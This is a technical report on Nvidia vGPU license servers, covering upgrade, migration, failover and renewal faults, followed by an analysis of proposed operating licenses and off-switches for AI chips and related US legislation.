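Nvidia advises customers to upgrade the DLS first, then download a new license file from the portal and install it before upgrading the drivers. This order is safe because newer DLS releases still support drivers back to release 13.0. If a company upgrades its drivers first, the upgraded VMs run unlicensed until it upgrades the DLS too.

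A DLS server can be recent and patched but still have a version number below 3.4, because Nvidia maintains a long-term support branch, numbered 3.1, alongside its regular releases. In the list of releases that Nvidia (2026) updated in June, 3.1.9 dates from January 2026 and 3.4.0 from October 2024. Nvidia mentions no exception for this branch, and it says in its lifecycle policy that it doesn't add new features to older releases, so 3.1.9 most likely can't license the newer drivers. Support for 3.1.9 ends in December 2026, so customers who use it need to move to a newer release anyway.

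DLS 3.4.0 dates from October 2024, so the first three-year license files could expire in October 2027 rather than December. Starting with DLS 3.4.1, the appliance warns administrators 90 days before a file expires.

### A DLS release that Nvidia withdrew

Nvidia withdrew DLS 3.0.0 because a fault kept VMs from getting licenses, according to Nvidia's release list (2024). The list gives no cause or date. DLS 2.1.0 came out in January 2023 and 3.1.0 in June 2023, so 3.0.0 probably came out between them. Customers who installed it could do little except move to another release.

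Nvidia has since dropped 3.0.0 from the list but doesn't mention the withdrawal in its lifecycle policy. In that policy, Nvidia still names DLS 3.0 as the basis of the long-term branch and tells customers with older servers to upgrade to "DLS 3.0 or later". In practice, they have to upgrade to 3.1 or later, and Nvidia's security patches also start with 3.1.

### Licenses taken on an entitlement's last day

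If a VM checks out a license on the last day of an entitlement and then fails to renew it, the lease expires early and the VM becomes unlicensed. Leases from earlier days renew normally and carry over to the customer's next entitlement, according to Nvidia.

Nvidia advises taking leases at least a day early. This is easy for VMs that run continuously, but office desktops that shut down every evening take a new license every morning, including on the last day.

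Suppose the engineering company's entitlement ends on a Friday and the next one begins on Saturday. A workstation that has been running since Thursday should keep its license, but one that starts at 08:00 on Friday gets a lease it may be unable to renew. The company could avoid this by asking users to leave their workstations on from Thursday until Saturday. If the fault has already occurred, Nvidia refers customers to its support team. Restarting the VM on Saturday might also work, since it would request a new license under the new entitlement.

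### Moving to a new DLS

Customers can upgrade a DLS by installing a new appliance and migrating the old one's data to it. After a migration, early releases failed to renew leases that VMs already held. Nvidia lists this fault as resolved in DLS 2.1.0, but the complete fix also requires each VM to run driver 13.6 or later within release 13, or 15.0 or later. Nvidia doesn't mention release 14, so VMs with those drivers may still have the problem.

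The licenses stayed active after the failed renewal, presumably until the leases ran out. With a one-day lease, an administrator could finish a migration in the evening, see that every VM was licensed, and find them unlicensed the next day. VMs could still check out new licenses from the migrated server, so restarting an affected VM should give it a new license.

Nvidia's release notes describe several other faults after upgrades:

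| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Migration fails when there is a lot of data (open in DLS 2.1.0, resolved in 3.2.0) | The new appliance shows no license server details, or no button to confirm the migration | Contact Nvidia's support team |
| Windows VMs can't return leases to an upgraded server (open in 3.2.0) | "Signature verification failed" in the error message | Restart the VM and let it renew once, or release the lease by hand |
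| VMs can't get licenses after an upgrade to 3.3 (resolved by 3.5.0) | "Invalid origin ref" in the error message | Install a release with the fix |

The second fault occurs because the upgrade doesn't preserve the credentials that the old server gave its VMs. It affects only VMs that try to return a license before contacting the upgraded server for anything else. If such a VM has already shut down, Nvidia tells administrators to select "Force Release" on the server or wait for the lease to expire. Administrators can therefore release an ordinary lease by hand in DLS 3.2.0, which also helps them recover licenses still held by crashed or deleted VMs.

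DLS 4.0.0 no longer supports the Online Upgrade method. Nvidia offers three other methods, depending on the version of the existing appliance, so customers with a written upgrade procedure should check it before their next upgrade.

### Driver upgrades that break licensing

An upgrade can break licensing inside the VM even when the license server is working. Nvidia's *After an upgrade of the Linux graphics driver from an RPM package* (2026) describes such a fault in vGPU releases 19.0 to 19.4. RPM is the package format of Red Hat Enterprise Linux and related systems. After the upgrade, the command `nvidia-smi vgpu -q` shows "N/A" as the license status, and restarting the licensing service fails with the message "Unit not found". The fix is to remove the old driver completely and then install the new one.

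Upgrading across several releases can also change which license system a VM needs. In the forum thread *Client fails to aquire license after driver upgrade. ESXI Host, Ubuntu Client*, an administrator upgraded from driver 460 to 535, after which previously licensed Ubuntu VMs could no longer get a license. Driver 460 belongs to vGPU release 12, which works only with the old license server, and driver 535 belongs to release 16, which needs NLS. The likely remedy is to move the licenses to NLS and copy a client configuration token to each VM.

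### Firewalls, proxies and rejected requests

A firewall or proxy that blocks port 443 or 80 can stop licensing for every VM behind it. An affected VM's log may contain messages such as "Connection timeout" or "DNS resolution failed". Nvidia suggests testing the connection from the VM with `ping` or `telnet`. `telnet` is the better test because it can check a specific port, whereas `ping` shows only that the server's address responds.

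Some companies require programs to log in to a proxy before they can reach the internet. According to Nvidia, drivers have been able to connect to CLS through such proxies since vGPU release 15.2. A company with an older driver would have to upgrade it, let licensing traffic bypass the proxy or use a DLS on its own network.

VMs can also reach the server and still not get a license:

- A CLS rejects any VM whose host name is `localhost`. Nvidia says this is deliberate, for security. The administrator can rename the VM or use a DLS, which accepts the name.
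- VMs with an invalid or empty MAC address may get the error "invalid origin environment" if their environment reuses MAC addresses. A driver fault causes this in vGPU releases 13.0 to 13.8 and 15.0 to 15.3, and Nvidia fixed it in 16.0.
- A DLS could put an IPv6 address in the token even though the VMs used an IPv4 network, so they couldn't find the server. Nvidia fixed this in DLS 2.1.0.

Clock errors can also make the server reject a request from a VM with a working connection.

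### How reliable CLS has been

On April 19, 2025, Nvidia's status page gave both CLS and the licensing portal an uptime of 100.0% over the previous 90 days and listed no incidents from April 5 to April 19. This record is good but short, and with no incidents listed, it doesn't show how long an outage might last. If Nvidia rounds uptime to one decimal place, there could still have been up to about an hour of downtime in those 90 days. An hour without CLS wouldn't affect a running VM with a one-day lease, but a VM that started during the outage could be slowed after 20 minutes.

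Nvidia uses the page for problems that "significantly affect" customers, so smaller faults may not appear there. Nvidia describes one such fault in the release notes for DLS 3.2.0, from October 2023. When CLS is busy, some responses take longer than the three seconds the driver allows, and the VM records a network failure. The driver then retries and usually succeeds. An administrator can normally ignore an occasional failure of this kind in a log if the VM later gets its license.

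On February 12, 2026, someone reported on Nvidia's developer forum that CLS was rejecting requests from a vGPU 17 driver with the message "Request body is not valid JSON". JSON is the text format the driver uses for its requests. The cause could be the driver, a change to CLS or a proxy that altered the request on the way. The thread had no replies when the forum's list showed 42 views. A fault affecting all CLS customers would probably have drawn more attention, so a local cause seems more likely.

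In another thread, *Nvidia-gridd failed to acquire license*, an administrator reports that licensing suddenly failed on all of their VMs with the message "No pool features found". Recreating the license server didn't help. A second user had the same problem with a DLS, vGPU 19 and a valid token. Nobody in the thread confirms a cause, but the message suggests that the server found no suitable licenses in its pool, so the allocation, its expiry date and the VM's profile are worth checking first.

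Customers can't add a backup server to a CLS. They could keep a DLS for emergencies, but it would need its own licenses and token. They would have to set it up in advance, because CLS runs on the portal where they download license files, and an outage might affect both. During the outage, they would also have to copy the DLS token to each VM and restart the licensing service.

### Faults inside a DLS

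Customers with a DLS have to deal with its faults themselves. In one fault that Nvidia describes, VMs fail to renew their licenses because the DLS software loses its connection to the database. The log shows "network error on write". The remedy is to restart the DLS or the affected services.

A full disk can have similar effects. Before DLS 3.1, records of registered VMs could accumulate until they filled the disk. The database then began closing connections, and administrators couldn't log in to fix the problem. Nvidia later fixed another fault in which large mail logs filled the disk. Since release 3.2.0, the DLS can send email alerts about disk space, memory, processor use and service availability.

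The certificate that Nvidia included with older Delegated License Service (DLS) appliances expired on November 14, 2023. Security scans report the expiry, and administrators could mistake it for the cause of an outage, but Nvidia says it does not affect how the DLS works.

### Clusters of up to nine servers

To keep licenses available when a DLS fails, a customer can combine two to nine of them in a high-availability cluster. Nvidia has allowed more than two since vGPU release 16.1. One server, the primary, issues all the licenses, and the others, the secondaries, stand by to replace it. The primary continually sends them its records of current leases.

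A program called Heartbeat runs on every server and looks for faults. Nvidia lists five conditions that trigger a failover, in which a secondary takes over from the primary:

1. One of the primary's services doesn't respond to a health check.
2. The database doesn't answer a simple test query.
3. Processor, memory or disk use exceeds a set limit.
4. Too many requests for authentication or leases fail within a set time.
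5. A secondary finds that the primary is down or that its lease service doesn't respond.

The fourth check can detect a server that seems healthy but isn't issuing licenses. Nvidia doesn't give the limits for the third and fourth checks or say how long a failover takes.

If there are several secondaries, the one that has been running longest becomes the primary. The failed server rejoins as a secondary once it is repaired. In a two-server cluster, the remaining server has no backup until then, so the customer should repair the failed one quickly.

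### What happens to leases during a failover

A failover doesn't cancel existing leases. Suppose the factory's 35 VMs use a cluster of two DLS servers and the primary loses power. The secondary already has a record of the VMs' leases, so it can renew them as usual. A VM that starts during the switch has to retry until the secondary takes over, but its GPU isn't slowed if that takes less than 20 minutes.

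The VMs also have to find the new primary. DLS 3.6.0 introduced a virtual IP address for clusters of VM-based appliances. This address moves to the new primary during a failover, so VMs can keep using it and, according to Nvidia, don't need to be reconfigured. Customers without this feature should test whether VMs can still renew their licenses after the primary is shut down.

Failover depends on up-to-date lease records. Without them, a secondary server could treat licenses already in use as available, or fail to recognize a VM that tried to renew. A fault in some earlier releases kept the servers from sharing these records. Nvidia lists the fault as resolved in DLS 3.2.0.

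A secondary server that loses contact with the others treats them as failed and makes itself the primary, so a network fault between the servers can leave the cluster with two primaries. If VMs could reach both, the factory's cluster might lend up to 70 licenses from a pool of 35. Nvidia doesn't say whether anything prevents this.

When the connection returns, the servers don't synchronize on their own. According to Nvidia, the administrator has to check which role the separated server now has. If it is the primary, the administrator restarts all the other servers. If it is a secondary, only that server needs a restart. In DLS 3.2.0, the server's Events page doesn't show failovers triggered by Heartbeat, so administrators have to rely on email alerts or the log files.

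After a complete outage, many VMs may request licenses at once. In Nvidia's tests with simulated clients, a minimum-size DLS took 50 seconds to process requests that 1,000 clients sent within 20 seconds. The surge should therefore add little delay at most sites.

### Faults that a second server does not prevent

A cluster helps when one server fails and another still works. It doesn't help when the servers share the fault, or when the fault is in the VM or its network connection:

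| Fault | Does a second DLS help? |
|---|---|
| Power or hardware failure | Yes, if the servers run on separate hardware |
| Stalled service or database | Usually |
| Full disk | Only if the second server still has space |
| Too many requests | Not for long, since the new primary gets the same load |
| Driver too new for the DLS | No, if both servers run the old release |
| Fault in a DLS release, as with 3.0.0 | No, if both servers run that release |
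| Lease taken on an entitlement's last day | No, the entitlement is the same |
| Lapsed license file or exhausted pool | No, the servers share the licenses |
| Lease renewal failing after a migration | No, if the new primary has the same fault |
| Firewall or proxy that blocks the VM | No, unless the second server is on a route that is open |
| Wrong clock or broken driver in the VM | No |

Adding processors and memory to an overloaded DLS works better than adding a second server. In Nvidia's tests, doubling the processors and memory from the minimum raised a DLS's capacity from 5 clients per second to 13.

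Testing on one VM before an upgrade can catch several of the other faults. An administrator can install the new driver on that VM, restart it and check that it gets a license. To test a server migration, the administrator should use a VM that already holds a lease from the old server and wait for at least one renewal, because testing only a new checkout would have missed the renewal fault that Nvidia fixed in DLS 2.1.0.

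## How proposed operating licenses for AI chips would work

Nvidia's vGPU licenses cover software, and a company can apparently train AI models on whole GPUs without one. Under a proposal called offline licensing, the chip itself would need a license to compute. The license would be a small signed file that lets one chip do a limited amount of work. After doing that work, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner installed a new license. The chip would check the file itself, without contacting a server.

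An operating license of this kind is separate from an export license, which is a government's permission to ship a chip abroad.

### What the licenses are for

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a smuggled chip computes as fast as a legal one. Under offline licensing, a smuggled or stolen chip would work only until its license ran out. Its new owner would then need another license from a regulator, which could refuse.

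The second aim is to let a regulator halt computation in an emergency. If an AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities, the regulator could stop issuing licenses, and the affected chips would stop computing as their licenses expired. The regulator wouldn't have to send a shutdown command, which might never reach a chip that is offline in an unknown place.

The idea of operating licenses for AI chips comes from two reports published in January 2024. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The report presented the licenses as a way to manage national security risks while protecting the privacy of chip users. The other report, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, divided any such scheme into the license, a meter that measures use, and a "throttling action"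 that limits an unlicensed chip.

### Petrie's firmware design

Both reports covered many mechanisms and left the details of licensing open. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version that chipmakers could deliver quickly, through a firmware update. Each license contains:

- the identity of the chip it is for
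- a license number
- an allowance, measured in clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock)
- the regulator's digital signature

The regulator creates the signature with a private key that it keeps secret. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to the time a chip is in use. Clock cycles don't show what kind of work a chip is doing, but this design only has to turn chips on or off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other things a chip could meter, such as energy or the amount of data it moves to and from memory. Some of these would help distinguish AI training from other work.

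In Petrie's design, the chip goes through these steps:

1. When it starts, the chip verifies its firmware and then looks for a license in its own memory.
2. It checks that the license carries its own identity, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the signature is genuine.
3. If the license passes, the chip records the number as used, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
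4. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.
5. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no computation until the owner supplies one.

The halt in step 4 comes without a grace period or gradual slowdown. An owner with regulatory approval should rarely notice it, because the chip could store several licenses and start the next one automatically.

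### How long a license lasts

The example license in the paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.7 GHz, an assumed but realistic speed of 1.7 billion cycles per second, that gives

**10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days**

This is close to seven days, the longest lease a VM can request from Nvidia's license server. But the license runs out after a set number of clock cycles rather than on a set date, so it would last 9.6 days at 1.2 GHz, and a chip that is switched off uses none of it.

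A chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current allowance, so one that restarts after two days wastes 4.8 days of computation. Owners would need spare licenses to cover restarts, but these would delay an emergency halt. A chip with one license in use and three in reserve could run for up to 27 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licenses, regulators ask for signed evidence from the chip that it has used its earlier ones.

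A regulator could make each license smaller, but the chip has to keep a permanent record of the licenses it has used. Petrie estimates that the most suitable memory on existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. The table shows how many licenses a chip would need if it ran continuously for five years at 1.7 GHz.

| Allowance in cycles | One license lasts | Licenses in five years |
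|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 16 hours | About 2,700 |
| 10^15 | 6.8 days | About 270 |
| 10^16 | 68 days | About 27 |

If each license used one bit, the smallest allowance would not fit, and the example license might not either. A chip with 100 free bits would need licenses that last at least 18 days. On existing chips, the amount of free memory may therefore determine how quickly a regulator can stop them.

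The regulator would also have to sign many license files. A company with 100,000 chips, about the number O'Gara and colleagues give for training a leading model, would need around 14,700 of the example licenses every day. Software could handle most of this work, but someone would still have to decide which owners should get licenses.

### What the chip needs

Petrie's design depends on four protections:

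- **Verified firmware.** The chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed, so the license check stays in place.
- **No return to older firmware.** Versions from before the scheme have no license check, so the chip must refuse them.
- **Secure storage.** The record of used licenses must survive a loss of power, and the owner must not be able to change it. Otherwise the chip could not tell whether a license was new.
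- **A fixed identity.** Each chip needs a permanent identity of its own, so that a license for one chip works only on that chip.

According to Nvidia's product brief, the H100 NVL verifies its firmware and has rollback protection, which blocks older versions. Petrie infers that the H100 probably has everything the design needs, although Nvidia doesn't say how much secure memory is free.

A chip without enough secure memory could instead create a new random request each time it starts. The owner would send the request to the regulator and install the signed reply. The chip wouldn't need to keep a record of old licenses, but it would need a new reply from the regulator for every start.

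Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, and compared the work with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built into some of its cards in 2021. Licensing is probably simpler, since the chip doesn't have to recognize what type of work it is doing. Petrie acknowledged that firmware alone gives limited protection against a skilled owner with physical access to the chip. He saw the firmware approach as a first step until chips with stronger hardware protection arrived, and the same licenses would work on those chips too.

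### Who would issue the licenses

Petrie leaves the choice of regulator open but argues against giving chipmakers the role, because they have a commercial interest in keeping customers happy. A chipmaker could still distribute licenses that a regulator had signed. Owners of chips on isolated networks could send the regulator a list of chip identities, by email if necessary, and carry the licenses back by hand. The scheme could also require signatures from several regulators.

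Owners of existing chips would have little reason to install firmware that can stop their hardware. A government could order them to, or make the update a condition for buying more chips. Chipmakers might have an incentive to support licensing if governments allowed them to sell licensed chips to customers who can't buy AI chips now.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

According to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a GPU whose license has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance in RAND's version. This would nearly halt the training of a large model. A run that takes 30 days on licensed chips would take more than eight years, and 10,000 unlicensed GPUs would do the work of 100. For an owner whose renewal is merely late, the slowdown is much better than a full shutdown, because programs keep running and can return to full speed later.

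A chip could also limit only one function. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of memory transfers. They also cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) goes further and advocates continuous control, in which a chip normally runs AI at full speed and slows by an adjustable amount when needed. It argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats and would disrupt other work on the same system. This objection seems right for a data center with many customers, but it matters less for smuggled chips, because the regulator doesn't want any of their work to continue.

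### Building the check into the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes replacing the single firmware check with thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as routing data, and performs it only while its allowance is above zero. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. The block then generates a random number, the authorizer signs a license for that number, and the block adds to its allowance. Each authorized operation reduces the allowance by one.

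The blocks take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The larger costs are elsewhere:

- Chip designers have to fit thousands of extra blocks into the layout, and a faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's chip.
- A license request involves sending about 10 kB of data out of the chip. Operators of isolated data centers may object, because they would have to be sure it contained nothing confidential.
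- If the authorizer lost every copy of its signing keys, the chips would stop for good. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places.
- The authorizer has to sign far more licenses. Petrie's example assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day, which makes two billion a day. (The paper's five-year total of 36 trillion is ten times too high, but its argument doesn't depend on the difference.)

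Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, so that chips can keep running while a broken network connection is repaired. This helps only chips that stay on, because after a power cut every chip in the building would start with an allowance of zero and need a new license. The data center would therefore need another way to get licenses, such as a satellite link.

Another 2025 design puts the check in a separate "guarantee processor" that accompanies the AI chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, intend it mainly for international agreements, because the processor could also prove facts about what the chip had computed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on training very large models. Both uses would require governments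 to agree on who holds the keys. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, since many states would not accept chips that a foreign government could switch off. Requiring several governments to approve each license might help, but nobody has designed such a system in detail.

### Progress in 2026

*Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a license with both a budget and an expiry date. The chip halts when the budget runs out or the date passes, and a separate limit in the hardware caps what any license can allow. The expiry date fills a gap in Petrie's 2024 design, where an unused license stays valid indefinitely, but it requires the chip to have a clock its owner can't change.

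In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware-enforced licensing and off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari is more optimistic about licensing that builds on the security features of existing chips, which could be ready sooner but would not withstand a determined state.

Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that metering built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If chipmakers had begun in April 2026, it would reach enough chips between late 2031 and early 2034. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that until then, a large share of the world's AI computing would take place on older chips outside the scheme. A firmware update could cover some of those chips, which is the best argument for Petrie's first design.

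### Location checks and the law

As of December 5, 2026, no government appears to require operating licenses for AI chips. The US Congress is close to requiring a different measure, a way to detect whether exported chips have gone where they aren't allowed.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make diversion checks a condition for sending advanced chips abroad. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a mechanism that can verify whether a chip "has been illegally diverted". The department could choose among several methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site and location checks over a network. Rehman argues that inspections should be unannounced and that a year is too long to wait.

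In a typical location check, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the chip takes to return a signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area.

A location check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An operating license would eventually stop the chip, even if nobody knew where it was. A regulator could combine the two by refusing new licenses to chips that fail the check, but the passage Rehman quotes doesn't require this. A chip could meet the passage's requirement through audits alone and still run at full speed after being smuggled.

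The chip industry questions whether even the location checks are feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia privately told him it could do the tracking. Nvidia did not confirm this.

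The Act is one of three chip bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the three bills for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, and the text could appear within days, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Another of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills is law yet. If the Chip Security Act passes this month with its March wording, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

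## How far Nvidia's system is a model for AI chip licenses

Nvidia's vGPU licensing already does, for commercial reasons, much of what a regulator would want from AI chip licenses. It issues permits that expire, and it slows GPUs if their permits aren't renewed. Researchers who propose chip licenses have pointed to other precedents. Petrie mentions the mining limits that Nvidia built into some cards in 2021, and O'Gara and colleagues mention Intel On Demand. This report makes its own comparison below, between vGPU licensing and Petrie's 2024 firmware design, which might run on chips that companies already own.

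| Point | Nvidia's vGPU licensing | Petrie's chip licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Nvidia sells licenses, and a server at Nvidia or the customer's site lends them | A regulator signs licenses for each chip |
| What runs out | Calendar time | Clock cycles |
| Identity | The MAC address of a network adapter | A permanent identity in the chip |
| Location of the limit | Software, apparently the guest driver | Firmware on the chip |
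| Without a license | Full capability for a while, then a slowdown | The chip halts |
| Isolated sites | A license server on the premises, or a file for one machine | Signed files that someone carries in |
| Use outside the gate | Ordinary computation on whole GPUs, apparently | Chips without the new firmware |

### Renewing permits for many machines

When Nvidia sells a license, the customer gets an entitlement that usually lasts a year or more, and a server automatically grants and renews leases under it. A regulator could work the same way. Officials would approve an owner once a year, after checking who the owner is and where the chips are, and software would issue short permits until the approval expired or was withdrawn.

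The load on license servers looks manageable. The 40 requests per second that Nvidia measured on a Cloud License Service (CLS) would be enough for 3.6 million machines on seven-day leases. Petrie's later hardware design, which licenses many circuits on each chip separately, would need two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, nearly 600 times the rate Nvidia measured.

Nvidia's withdrawn server release, the failed renewals after a migration and the clock errors all affected customers who had paid. A similar fault in a chip licensing system could stop lawful data centers across a whole country in the same week. A regulator would be wise to have the system only issue warnings for some months, as Nvidia did with GRID 4.1, before letting it stop any chip.

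A licensing system for AI chips would also have to document its limits better than Nvidia has. Operators can't plan for an outage if they don't know whether a permit stays valid for one day or seven without contact.

### Sites without a network connection

With Nvidia's Delegated License Service (DLS), an isolated site can have renewable licenses without any link to the vendor. This works because Nvidia trusts the customer, whose server can, for up to three years, issue leases that Nvidia doesn't see. A regulator could hardly give that power to a chip owner it might one day need to stop.

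Petrie's licenses would allow a safer kind of on-site server. Each license is a file that names one chip and carries the regulator's signature, so the server would only have to store the files and hand them out. Someone who took control of the server couldn't make new licenses. For a month of continuous work, an isolated site with 1,000 chips would need five of Petrie's example licenses per chip, or 5,000 small files. The regulator would give up about a month of control over the site, because it couldn't recall the files.

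### Calendar time, clock cycles and identity

A lease that runs on calendar time depends on two clocks agreeing. Petrie's licenses avoid that problem because the chip counts its own cycles, so a missed daylight saving change wouldn't disable a lawful owner's chip. But a cycle count has no end date, so an owner can store unused licenses and use them much later, whereas an ordinary Nvidia lease expires whether or not the machine is running.

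The regulator can also use cycle counts to estimate roughly the most training an owner could have done. If a chip performs at most 10^15 operations per second at 1.7 GHz, one of Petrie's example licenses, for 10^15 cycles, allows at most about 5.9 × 10^20 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would need at least 170,000 such licenses. A company that had received fewer could not have completed that run on its licensed chips. Lease records could support a similar estimate, but Nvidia holds them only for customers who use a CLS.

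Nvidia's use of the MAC address to identify VMs suits a pool of licenses that any VM can borrow, but it is too weak for a regulator because an administrator can usually change a VM's address. A permanent chip identity is stronger but less flexible. When a GPU breaks, its replacement can't use the remaining licenses and needs new ones. If 5% of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU cluster failed each year, the operator would have to request licenses for 500 replacements, more than one a day. Any slow reply would leave a lawful owner with an idle chip.

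### How much computation a withdrawn permit still allows

Neither system can cancel a permit on a machine that is out of contact. After a regulator decides to stop a cluster, the cluster can keep computing until its permits run out, so longer permits mean a longer delay.

Consider 10,000 GPUs that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, about the peak speed of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Training programs don't reach the peak. At 40% utilization, the cluster performs

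**10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second**

Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had trained most of those it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, a number that has also served as a regulatory threshold. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish says the company has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The table compares the delay with both numbers.

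| Delay after withdrawal | Operations | Share of 10^26 | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.35% | 3.5% |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4% | 24% |
| 27 days | 9.4 × 10^24 | 9.4% | 94% |
| 3 years | 3.8 × 10^26 | 380% | 3,800% |

The 27 days are for a chip with one of Petrie's licenses in use and three in reserve, and the three years are the maximum life of a DLS license file. If a regulator copied the DLS unchanged and then withdrew its approval from an isolated site, the owner could therefore still train several models with 10^26 operations each.

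Whether a week's delay is small beside 10^26 operations depends on the size of the cluster. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, about the number that O'Gara and colleagues give for training a leading model, can perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations in seven days, more than twice the threshold Anthropic recommends. Even the smaller cluster, which takes about 289 days to perform 10^26 operations, can still finish a run of that size if the regulator acts in the last week.

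Better algorithms make the problem worse, since a developer can train a stronger model with the same number of operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures for Claude to rapid algorithmic progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, calls the figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more computation. That correction is fair, but the concern still applies to the other models.

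The right permit length also depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. A week is only 0.4% of a smuggled chip's five-year working life, so week-long permits would barely weaken export controls. If the danger comes from an AI model that is already running, counting training operations is irrelevant, and the model could do a lot of harm before a week-long permit expires.

### The cost of stopping a lawful run

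Short permits move the risk onto owners who have done nothing wrong. Suppose the 10,000 GPUs hold one-day leases that renew after 15% of their length, and the license server fails for 36 hours. Each GPU will keep its license for at least 20 hours and 24 minutes after the failure, but with so many GPUs renewing at different times, some will keep it for barely longer than that.

Those few GPUs matter more in a training run than in an office, because the whole cluster in a large run waits when the first GPU slows or stops, while a desktop that loses its license affects one person. The run would therefore lose about 15.6 hours, or 156,000 GPU-hours, whereas with seven-day leases it would lose nothing. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the lost time would cost about $310,000, and if the program crashed, the run would also lose any work done since the last save.

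Every licensed owner would depend on the regulator's server, so the loss would be much larger than at one company. If a million GPUs stood idle for the same 15.6 hours, the cost would be about $31 million. A withdrawal would normally affect only one owner, so a regulator that gave everyone one-day permits would risk an occasional loss on that scale to stop a rare offender six days sooner.

Permits of different lengths seem better than a single length. An owner with a good record and regular inspections could get seven-day permits, while an owner under investigation could get one-day permits. Shortening an owner's permits wouldn't help at once, because the chips could still use up the longer permits they already held. So the regulator would have to shorten them when it first became suspicious, before it had enough evidence to withdraw its approval.

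Running more than one license server would also help, but it wouldn't protect against a bug that all the servers share. A regulator could reduce that risk by having two organizations issue permits with software they had written separately. Both would then need signing keys, which would give thieves a second target.

### Slowing against halting

Petrie's chip stops when it has no valid license, while Nvidia's system only slows the GPU. With vGPU for Compute, the end result may be nearly the same, since Nvidia describes the slowed state as "an idle level". The larger difference is that an owner who loses contact with Nvidia's server has a grace period to repair the fault. A slowed program may also be able to continue where it was, whereas someone has to restart a halted program from the last saved state.

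A slowed chip still does some work, which is a drawback for the regulator. At 1% of normal speed, as in RAND's version of chip licensing, the 10,000-GPU cluster would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations in a year, roughly half of what it does in a week at full speed. That seems tolerable for one cluster. A million smuggled chips could do as much work as 10,000 licensed ones, but they would need so much building space and electricity that this would probably be a poor way to train a model.

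Ideally, a chip would slow gradually when a renewal failed by accident and halt when the regulator had refused it. An offline chip can't distinguish the two, because in both cases no new license arrives. The regulator could send a signed refusal, but an owner who wanted to keep computing wouldn't install it. The same rule therefore has to cover both cases, and any leniency meant for honest owners also lets dishonest ones compute for longer. For example, two days at half speed would give the cluster as much computation as one more day at full speed.

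A short slowdown followed by a halt seems better than an immediate halt. The slowdown allows little extra computing compared with a seven-day permit, and it gives operators a last chance to notice the fault. But they would need a clearer warning than the log entry that Nvidia's driver writes on Linux.

### Owners who do not want to comply

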